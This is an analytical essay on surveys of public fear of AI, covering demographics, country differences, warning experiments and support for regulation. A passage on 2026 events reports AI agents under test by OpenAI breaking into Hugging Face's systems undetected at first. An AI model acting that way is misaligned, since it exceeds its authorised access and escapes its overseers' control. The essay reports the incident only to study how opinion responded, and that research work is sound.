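Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues tried to explain the gender gap with a survey of nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. They asked whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 10. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both below the middle of the scale, as NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men* reports. The survey also used questions about lotteries to measure people's general willingness to take risks. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*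 reports that attitudes to risk and exposure to AI help explain the gap. If so, some of the gap is not specific to machines, and we should expect a similar one for other risky technologies. Women who expect to gain less from AI could also score higher on this question without being more afraid of it.

The largest difference in the Chapman table is between education levels. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, college graduates were also more supportive of developing AI, by 0.18 standard deviations after adjusting for income, age and other characteristics, according to an appendix from GovAI. People with less education were not more afraid of unemployment in the Chapman survey, which is evidence against the explanation that graduates feel safer because they expect to keep their jobs. Graduates may also know more about AI or have more trust in the institutions that build it, but neither survey can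 separate these explanations.

The pattern by age has changed too fast for age itself to be the cause. Pew Research Center's earlier report *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* found that older adults were more likely to express concern about some AI developments. In 2024, 59% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of adults under 30. By June 2026, according to Pew, the figure for adults under 30 had risen to 55%, while the figure for those 65 and over was still 59%. The least concerned group was people aged 50 to 64, at 47%.

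Most of the rise from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026 must come from young adults becoming more worried, less excited, or both. Turnover in the youngest group can't explain it, because only about a quarter of the group changed in that time, as people turned 18 or 30. For turnover alone to produce the rise, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

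Expected job losses may explain concern about AI among adults under 30, but they explain it less well in other age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share rose from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect fewer jobs but among the most concerned.

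In 2018 Democrats were 0.20 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. A profile of the typical person who fears AI may therefore be out of date within a few years.

### Knowledge and use of AI

People who understand AI might be less afraid of it. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that knowledge of AI, closeness to it and its framing in the media all shape how people see it. In GovAI's results, people with programming experience were 0.30 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI, the largest difference for any characteristic in the analysis. A degree in computer science or engineering made almost no further difference (0.05). Programming may make AI less mysterious, but people who like computers are also more likely to learn to program.

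AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. In surveys from 2024, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of adults, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In a separate forecasting project, experts consistently predicted much faster progress than the public did, so their optimism doesn't come from expecting AI to remain weak. But many experts earn their living from AI, and people who thought it was harmful may have chosen another career, so the gap doesn't show how the public would feel if it knew as much as the experts do.

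An experiment gives better evidence about the effect of using AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 study of 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. The researchers randomly encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the rest not to. The tasks were improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. Those encouraged to use ChatGPT were less likely afterwards to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to support government limits on its use. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs.

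The researchers chose at random which participants to encourage to use ChatGPT, so prior enthusiasm can't explain the result. But they asked their questions in the same survey, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. The tasks also showed ChatGPT as an obedient assistant. A participant who watched it tidy up an email learned something about its usefulness, but little about whether people could control a much more powerful system.

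Outside the experiment, use and worry can rise together. Pew Research Center reports that most Americans under 30 say they use chatbots, and that this age group is the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. They were as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it. People may learn things about AI from three years of daily use that they would not learn in half an hour.

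### Belief in machine minds and science fiction

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, American adults who attributed more mind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were less likely to see AI as a threat and less cautious about developing it. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the survey, which asked to what extent these models had 14 mental capacities. One might expect people who see a mind in AI to fear it more, because a machine with its own goals seems more likely to escape control than a mere tool.

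The list of capacities may explain much of this. It included being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping goals that are safe for humans, and anyone who thinks AI has those qualities has less reason to fear it. A factor analysis put the capacities most relevant to fear of losing control, which were seeking power, having motivations and deciding goals, into a separate group. Pauketat and colleagues suggested studying how that group relates to fears about autonomy, but their correlations with threat used the average of all 14 capacities. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, respondents on average rated the models' capacity for seeking power at 44.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 45.7 they gave for keeping human-safe goals.

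The direction of causation is also unclear. People who like AI may be more willing to believe it has a mind, and people who feel threatened by it may resist the idea. Changes over time don't resolve this. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more likely to say both that AI thinks and feels and that it may be harmful, but in the 2023 supplement, people who held one of these beliefs more strongly tended to hold the other less strongly.

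Pauketat and colleagues named age, gender, political orientation, religion and exposure to AI as the most consistent predictors of attitudes. Each predicted at least five of eight measures. Only three of the eight were about danger (existential risk, perceived threat and caution). The other five covered trust, positive emotions, belief in machine minds and how people should treat AI, so a characteristic could count as a consistent predictor without predicting fear at all. The exposure measure combined how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch material about it, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

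There is only weak evidence that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, though it is a popular explanation. In the Chapman survey, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid, with a correlation of 0.06. Adding science fiction viewing to the five personal characteristics explained another 0.4% of the variation in fear. The viewing question also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, which may have diluted any effect of films about robots.

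In the AIMS supplement, agreement that "reality matches science fiction" correlated weakly with seeing more risk from AI and moderately with trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Fans of science fiction also felt more positive about AI. Perhaps people who enjoy stories about intelligent machines find such machines both exciting and dangerous. These surveys can't rule out a cultural effect that reaches nearly everyone, since people who have never seen *The Terminator* may still know what it is about.

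### Fear of machines and powerlessness

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how the British public felt about eight common stories about AI, four meant as hopes and four as fears. The market research firm GfK surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the sample to resemble the population. People who had heard of AI rated each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

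| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (hope) | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let people live forever (hope) | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend (hope) | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (hope) | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people more machine than human (fear) | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us (fear) | 45% | 7% | 30% |
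| Make people prefer AI to human company (fear) | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace the need for them (fear) | 51% | 8% | 35% |

Only the stories about easier and longer lives aroused more excitement than concern. The story about computers becoming more powerful than people comes closest to the fear of losing control, and it worried slightly fewer people than the last two. But those two overlap, because the story about over-reliance mentioned jobs, relationships and socialising together, which Cave and colleagues acknowledged was an oversight.

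More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard the story about computers becoming more powerful than people. Women are usually warier than men, so having heard such stories is unlikely to explain the difference in wariness.

At the end of the survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. In about 30% of the explanations, people said that nobody asks for or wants their views ("Who is going to ask me?" one wrote), and in about 30% they mentioned a lack of technical expertise. Others blamed companies, politicians or technological progress that they saw as unstoppable, and many older people thought nobody would listen to them because of their age. Most of the reasons Cave and colleagues describe concern people and institutions, and none is that machines would disobey.

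This feeling of powerlessness differs from a fear of machines. People who fear machines worry that AI will not do what its makers want, while people who feel powerless may worry that it will. A reliable off switch held by an AI company could reassure the first group but not the second. Both worries count as control fear, but people can also feel powerless without worrying, as many presumably do about the design of aircraft.

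The 61.8% figure has no equivalent for other technologies. People also answered the question after considering eight dramatic futures, which may have made them feel less powerful. Agreement bias would have had the opposite effect, leading some people to say they had influence when they didn't think so. In 1972, Californians felt as shut out of decisions about space travel as of decisions about computer data banks, so feelings of powerlessness may have more to do with politics and business than with AI.

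Pew asked Americans about something more personal in 2025, and 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. This is different from control over how AI is developed. A person might be able to refuse a chatbot but have no say in how a company trains it, or might work in AI research and still be unable to avoid an automated hiring system. Some people who feel they lack control may also not mind. In the same survey, 61% wanted more control, but the totals show only that at least 18% of adults both felt they had little or no control and wanted more.

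The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think tank's commentary on its author's polling, describes a similar distinction. When asked to choose, voters were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about humans losing control of it. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was moving power towards companies and employers. Among business leaders, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority, though they were presumably thinking more of suppliers and competitors than of machines escaping human control.

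Trust in those who build and regulate AI should therefore matter, but there is little evidence about individuals. People in the AIMS supplement who trusted AI more saw less risk in it. That result is close to circular, because trusting a machine is nearly the same as not fearing it. The trust measure covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI, but not companies or governments.

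Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. People in Singapore and Indonesia are also among the most optimistic about AI. This is some evidence that trust in government may make people less afraid, but people who are doing well may both trust their government and welcome new technology, without either attitude causing the other. A pattern across countries also doesn't show that, within one country, people who trust the government are less afraid.

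### Why countries differ

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Of these, 52% said that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 59% said these had more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI reports that people in North America and Europe tended to be more nervous and less excited, while excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. These questions measure general concern about products, so they can't show whether Indonesians are less afraid than Americans of losing control over machines.

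Agreement bias can't be the whole explanation. If Indonesians were simply more likely to agree with any statement, they should also have agreed more often that AI made them nervous.

The make-up of online samples is a more serious problem. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet Stanford HAI notes that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with national income. Part of this contrast may arise because the survey figures cover only employees, but the Nigerian respondents were also more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole.

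The researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This makes it less likely that differences between the samples explain the whole result, but the adjustment can't show what people who are not online think. Suppose half of a country's adults are online, and 75% of them are optimistic about AI, compared with 45% of the other half. An online poll would report that 75% of adults are optimistic, when the true figure is 60%.

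Another possible explanation is economic growth, since people who expect to become richer may be more willing to accept disruption. In the Ipsos survey, people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were relatively hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. In the United States, 33% expected AI to make their own job better, compared with 40% across all countries. Singapore is already rich, so optimism is not confined to countries that are catching up with richer ones. These answers are also a weak test of the explanation, because they may only reflect how much people like AI.

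India fits this explanation poorly. Its economy is growing fast, but the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, even with only 500 respondents each year. A country's culture and growth prospects don't normally change that much in a year, so news, new products or a change in the sample is a more plausible cause.

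The best evidence that culture affects fear of AI comes from Dong, Conway and colleagues, who surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They predicted in advance that people would fear AI more in an occupation the less they thought it could have the qualities they require for that job. If people in one country think a judge needs compassion and doubt that AI could have it, for example, they should fear an AI judge more than people elsewhere who mainly want a judge to be consistent. The results supported the prediction.

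This helps explain why people in a country can fear AI in one job but not in another, a difference that a single ranking of countries from optimistic to pessimistic would hide. Twenty countries is a small sample for testing explanations of national differences, and people who already dislike AI may be quicker to say that it lacks what a job requires. The fear in this study is also partly that machines lack the mental abilities for the work, which differs from the classic fear of losing control to machines that have too much mental ability.

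## What news, warnings and incidents do to control fears

Education, age and culture change slowly, so they can't explain why fear of AI sometimes jumps within a year, as it did in India between 2024 and 2025. News is an obvious possible cause. But a rise in fear after an event is only weak evidence that the event caused it, because other things happen in the same months and survey answers drift even when little happens.

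### Thirty years of newspaper stories

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examines how New York Times coverage of AI changed from January 1986 to May 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark which hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

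A paragraph counted if at least one worker voted for it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs counted this way did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but also lost 41% of the correct paragraphs.

The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The number of AI articles also climbed steeply from late 2009, so readers' exposure to such stories must have grown even faster than the share did. But there were only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, about eight a year, so the 1980s figure probably rests on a handful of articles.

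Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion because no other collection of text went back so far, but polls suggest that it is a poor one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, but in the American polls of 1987 and 2015, people who expected more harm than good from AI clearly outnumbered those who expected more good.

Reporters write about what scientists and companies are doing, whether or not the public is worried about it. A 2009 article that Fast and Horvitz quote described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The article is good evidence of what experts were discussing, but it doesn't show whether readers were frightened, reassured or uninterested.

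### Britain's jump in 2023

A British series comes closer to showing that fear itself responds to events. YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three causes they thought most likely to make humans extinct. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause gained over those 15 months. Even if each survey had reached only 1,000 people, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3 points, so chance can't explain the jump.

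However, the question measures how AI ranks among dangers, and someone could move it from fourth to third without becoming more afraid. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime also stayed at around 10% over the year. AI seems to have moved up people's list of dangers while their expectation of disaster stayed the same.

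YouGov also asked whether the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that increase had come by 2022, when the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction had risen by only 2 points. Support for plans therefore grew more gradually than the share naming AI, which jumped after 2022.

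The two obvious causes of the jump are ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the public warnings of extinction that followed in spring 2023, the best known of which was the CAIS statement in May. YouGov's series has no reading between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

American polls help a little in choosing between the two explanations. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, Monmouth found almost the same share of pessimists as in 2015, so the release had not yet made Americans more pessimistic. Pew's measure of general concern rose between December 2022 and August 2023, which fits either explanation. YouGov (2023) found no more worry about extinction in November 2023 than in April, before the CAIS statement. The statement doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect on that measure, although the April poll had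 itself followed an open letter from technology leaders calling for a pause.

The warnings are still the likelier explanation for the British jump, because a statement that lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war comes close to giving people an answer to a question about the causes of extinction, while using ChatGPT to draft a letter does not. But this is a guess about how people answer, and many Britons encountered ChatGPT and the warnings in the same few months. When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 52% said its everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and only 17% said its apocalyptic potential.

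### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news by choosing at random who reads it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Through Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

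Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read that AI could cause a catastrophe, one read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between the groups.

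The experiment tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. If that is true, people who read the catastrophe headlines should rate present harms as less serious than the control group does.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on average ratings | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
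| AI is capable of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

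The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI capable of catastrophe. The effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. This result is a little fragile, because when the June participants rated the same thing on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and was not statistically significant after the correction.

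The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, with more participants, the effect was slightly positive. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and judged AI more capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for the attitudes they measured.

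One danger could still distract institutions from the other. A person can rate both highly without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

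The experiments also can't show how long the effect lasts, because each person took part only once. Reading five alarming headlines in a row is stronger exposure than most people get in a day, though weaker than months of real coverage. And because the control group read nothing, the difference between the groups includes any effect of simply being made to think about AI.

People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may not act on that belief. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages describe nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, which gives them practical experience of persuading people but also an interest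 in the results.

### A lecture at Harvard

An hour of argument might change people's minds more than skimming five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the case that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten human extinction. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and questions from the audience for another 13.

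*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Because it mentions loss of power, it is closer to measuring fear of losing control than most poll questions about extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change theirs.

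The starting figure shows how unusual these people were. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about companies, gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard group already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Because of this self-selection, the rise may not apply to people who would never attend such a talk, though self-selection can't by itself produce a rise between two surveys.

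Forty people in the audience also answered only the first survey, and if they were the least impressed, the result overstates the average effect. If none of them changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Ideally, Kestin and Soares would have sent half of these people, chosen at random, to a talk on something else and asked them the same questions twice. Careless answering probably doesn't explain the rise, since it would have produced about as many falls as increases. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Thinking about the end of humanity for an hour might also raise estimates, however good the arguments are.

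Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which is the strongest hint that the lecture's arguments mattered. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. However, newcomers may also defer more to a confident speaker, which could explain the same pattern. Like the headline experiments, the lecture study measured opinions only once after the warning.

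In the American survey of late 2024 that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Perhaps people who follow the subject hear more warnings, or perhaps worried people follow it more closely.

### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported that neither company knew about it at first. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of such a disaster within ten years at more than 10%. Ortutay and Sanders reported that leaders of companies building the most advanced AI were by then calling for a slowdown. President Trump was resisting one because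 he feared China would gain an advantage.

This news should have raised fear of losing control, if any news can, because machines had acted beyond human direction and people who build such machines were saying that it could get worse. The public was also paying attention, as 69% in the September Reuters poll said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

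Polls from the same month suggest different effects. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans in a poll for *The Economist* called the risks of AI very serious. But answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life hardly changed.

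| In day-to-day life, AI will do… | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University (2026) and the latest from the Quinnipiac University Poll. Pessimism rose by 11 points, but all of the increase came before the break-in. Part of the increase occurred because fewer people had no opinion, but the share of pessimists among those who took a side also rose, from 54% to 62%, before falling to 61%. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, the change from March to September could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. That range rules out a large jump that lasted until the end of September.

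These results don't conflict, because the CBS figure measures opinion at a single time and the Quinnipiac comparison measures change over time. CBS News does not appear to have published an earlier answer to its question about models acting on their own. The results CBS News (2026) released from a May poll cover jobs and the motives of AI companies, among other things. Most Americans might have given the same answer about autonomous models before the break-in.

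A mid-September poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity also has no earlier reading to compare with. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the poll followed warnings from industry figures, but a single reading can't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

The gap between the parties in the Economist poll could be a reaction to Trump's opposition to a slowdown, but there was already a gap in March, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. The gap in September was 24 points, but on a different question, so it is unclear whether it widened.

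### Which answers respond to events

One of the few poll questions asked shortly before and after the September warnings comes from Reuters. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If the August poll was as large as September's, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Both polls came after the break-in, so comparing them shows little about its effect.

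Concern about the pace of AI was high well before the autumn. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll from May in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. In an Associated Press poll in October, 64% said it was developing too fast. The polls used different samples and probably different wording, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern had fallen. But a journalist who saw only the October result could easily have concluded that the break-in caused an opinion most Americans already held.

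Other negative feelings had also been growing for some time. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The September warnings can't have caused that rise, or the rise Gallup reported in July in the share who see more harm than good. There is no reading from just before July to show whether the break-in added to the anger.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life may not measure control fear well. A person can be alarmed by agents that break into another company's computers and still expect AI to keep helping with everyday tasks. The headline experiments are consistent with this, since their clearest effect was on whether people thought AI could cause a catastrophe. If real news works like those headlines, it should change answers about what AI might do on its own more than answers about everyday harm and good.

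The 2026 polls can't test that prediction properly. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is closer to the subject, but Quinnipiac apparently hadn't asked it before. YouGov asked about the decline of human oversight in April, but apparently hasn't asked again since the break-in. YouGov did repeat its extinction question by September, and the summer's news may have contributed to the sharp rise among liberals since 2023, but a three-year comparison can't show how much of that rise came after July.

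Worry about extinction also changes without such an incident. YouGov reported that it rose by 6 points among Americans between March and June 2025, when nothing comparable to the break-in happened. Even a 6-point rise between the spring and autumn of 2026 would therefore have been weak evidence that the break-in caused it.

A better way to estimate a story's immediate effect is to compare people who answer the same survey just before and just after it breaks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 652 people in late June 2026 and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. If a major story broke between two such rounds, the difference in answers would give a reasonable estimate. The groups would need to be larger, though, because with margins of error of about 5 points each, only a difference of about 7 points or more would stand out from chance.

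### Whether the change lasted

The latest measurement is the Associated Press poll of October, which did not repeat an earlier question. No poll from November or early December appears to have repeated any of the September questions. It is therefore unknown whether the autumn's worry has lasted, and uncertain how much of it was new.

The experience of 2023 suggests that a few more weeks of polling would not settle whether the fear will last. Americans' worry about extinction eventually fell, but the clear drop appeared only in the survey of late 2024. A poll taken six months after the warnings would have suggested that the fear was lasting.

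Another interview with Annenberg's panel would be especially useful because the same people had already answered twice by 19 July, well before the September warnings. The margin of error was under 4 points for changes between those two interviews in how they expected AI to affect the country. That question is about general concern, however, so the panel would also need to be asked about losing control, and Annenberg has no answers on that from before the break-in.

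## Whether people who fear losing control want stricter rules

Fear of AI can matter for policy even if it rises and falls with the news, provided that fearful people want different rules from everyone else. The fullest American test comes from the AIMS supplement of mid-2023, in which 1,099 adults answered questions about danger, trust and regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used these answers in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* to predict each person's support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it.

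### Perceived risk, trust and support for restrictions

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging four answers on a scale from 1 to 7, one on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and three on whether robots and AI may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. They measured support for a slowdown by combining answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. Their measure of support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On average, respondents slightly favoured both slowdowns (4.79) and bans (4.71), where 4 is neutral.

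The researchers used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts an answer while holding the others constant. They started with personal characteristics such as age, sex, income, politics and exposure to AI. They then added trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems, and finally perceived risk.

| AIMS supplement, 2023 | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
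| Coefficient for trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Coefficient for trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| Coefficient for trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Variation explained by personal characteristics | 8% | 6% |
| Variation explained after adding trust | 28% | 20% |
| Variation explained after adding perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

The coefficients come from the full model and are in standard deviations. If two people are otherwise alike but one scores a standard deviation (1.62 points) higher on perceived risk, the model predicts that this person will score about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and 1 point higher on support for bans, which are large differences on a seven-point scale.

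Perceived risk was the best predictor in the study. Trust appears to add about as much to the prediction of support for a slowdown, partly because the researchers entered it into the model first. When two predictors overlap, the variation they both explain is attributed to the one entered first. On its own, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowdowns and 0.64 with support for bans, so it could explain 36% and 41% of the variation (the squares of the correlations). Trust and personal characteristics together would then add only about 10 points for slowdowns and 5 for bans.

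Trust in government had almost no simple correlation with support for restrictions on AI (−0.05 for slowdowns and −0.01 for bans). Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this pattern appears only among people with similar trust in AI companies and AI systems. People who trust government also tend to trust those companies and systems, which goes with opposing restrictions. Two of the three questions in the government measure were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person could believe without trusting them to do it well.

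Agreement bias could explain some of the link between perceived risk and support for stricter rules, since people who agree with everything would agree both that AI is dangerous and that governments should ban it. Respondents rated both their support for government regulation to slow AI and their opposition to it, which allows a rough check. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8. They added up to 8.3 (4.90 and 3.40), so the bias raised each average by only about 0.15 points. Agreement bias also can't explain why people who trusted AI more saw less risk in it, since it would have made people who reported more trust report more risk too.

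A more serious limitation is that none of the four questions about risk mentions control. The question closest to fear of losing control was whether people trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Bullock and colleagues counted it as part of trust in companies, so their results don't show how well it predicts support for restrictions by itself. Their study is good evidence that people who expect harm from AI want to restrict it, but only indirect evidence about people who fear losing control.

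### Fear of uncontrollable AI in Germany

A German survey from the same summer measured the fear of losing control more directly. The polling firm Forsa conducted it for the federal government in June 2023, interviewing a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses the responses. About 70% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The interviewers also asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and what people thought of the European Union's proposed AI regulation.

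The researchers used a Bayesian network, which represents people's answers as a web of linked probabilities. Each answer depends directly on a few others, called its parents, and the probability of any full set of answers is the product of these smaller probabilities:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

An algorithm searched for the network of links that best fitted the survey data, with a penalty for complexity, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. In the resulting network, fear of uncontrollable AI was linked to people's opinion of the EU regulation, and that opinion was linked to support for legal requirements.

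| Opinion of the proposed EU regulation | Share of people | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

Even among people who thought the EU regulation was too strict, nearly three-quarters wanted some legal requirements. Most of them seem to have objected to these particular rules rather than to regulating AI. But only about 23% of the public had heard of the EU regulation, so many people must have formed their opinion of it during the interview.

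Fear was closely related to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Of those who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the EU regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Yet the two groups hardly differed on whether there should be legal requirements. The published probabilities allow an estimate of support among the most fearful group:

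0.478 × 93.4% + 0.353 × 92.2% + 0.088 × 72.9% + 0.082 × 87.6% ≈ 91%

The same calculation gives 88% for the least fearful group. It assumes that fear is related to support only through people's opinion of the EU regulation, which is roughly how the network is built. Support differed more between people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media (92%) and those who had not (82%).

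Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU regulation but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. However, their own probability tables imply that fear accounts for less than 10% of the differences between individuals in opinions of the regulation, far below the reported 87.7%. The reported percentages are therefore more useful for ranking the predictors than for judging how strong any of them is.

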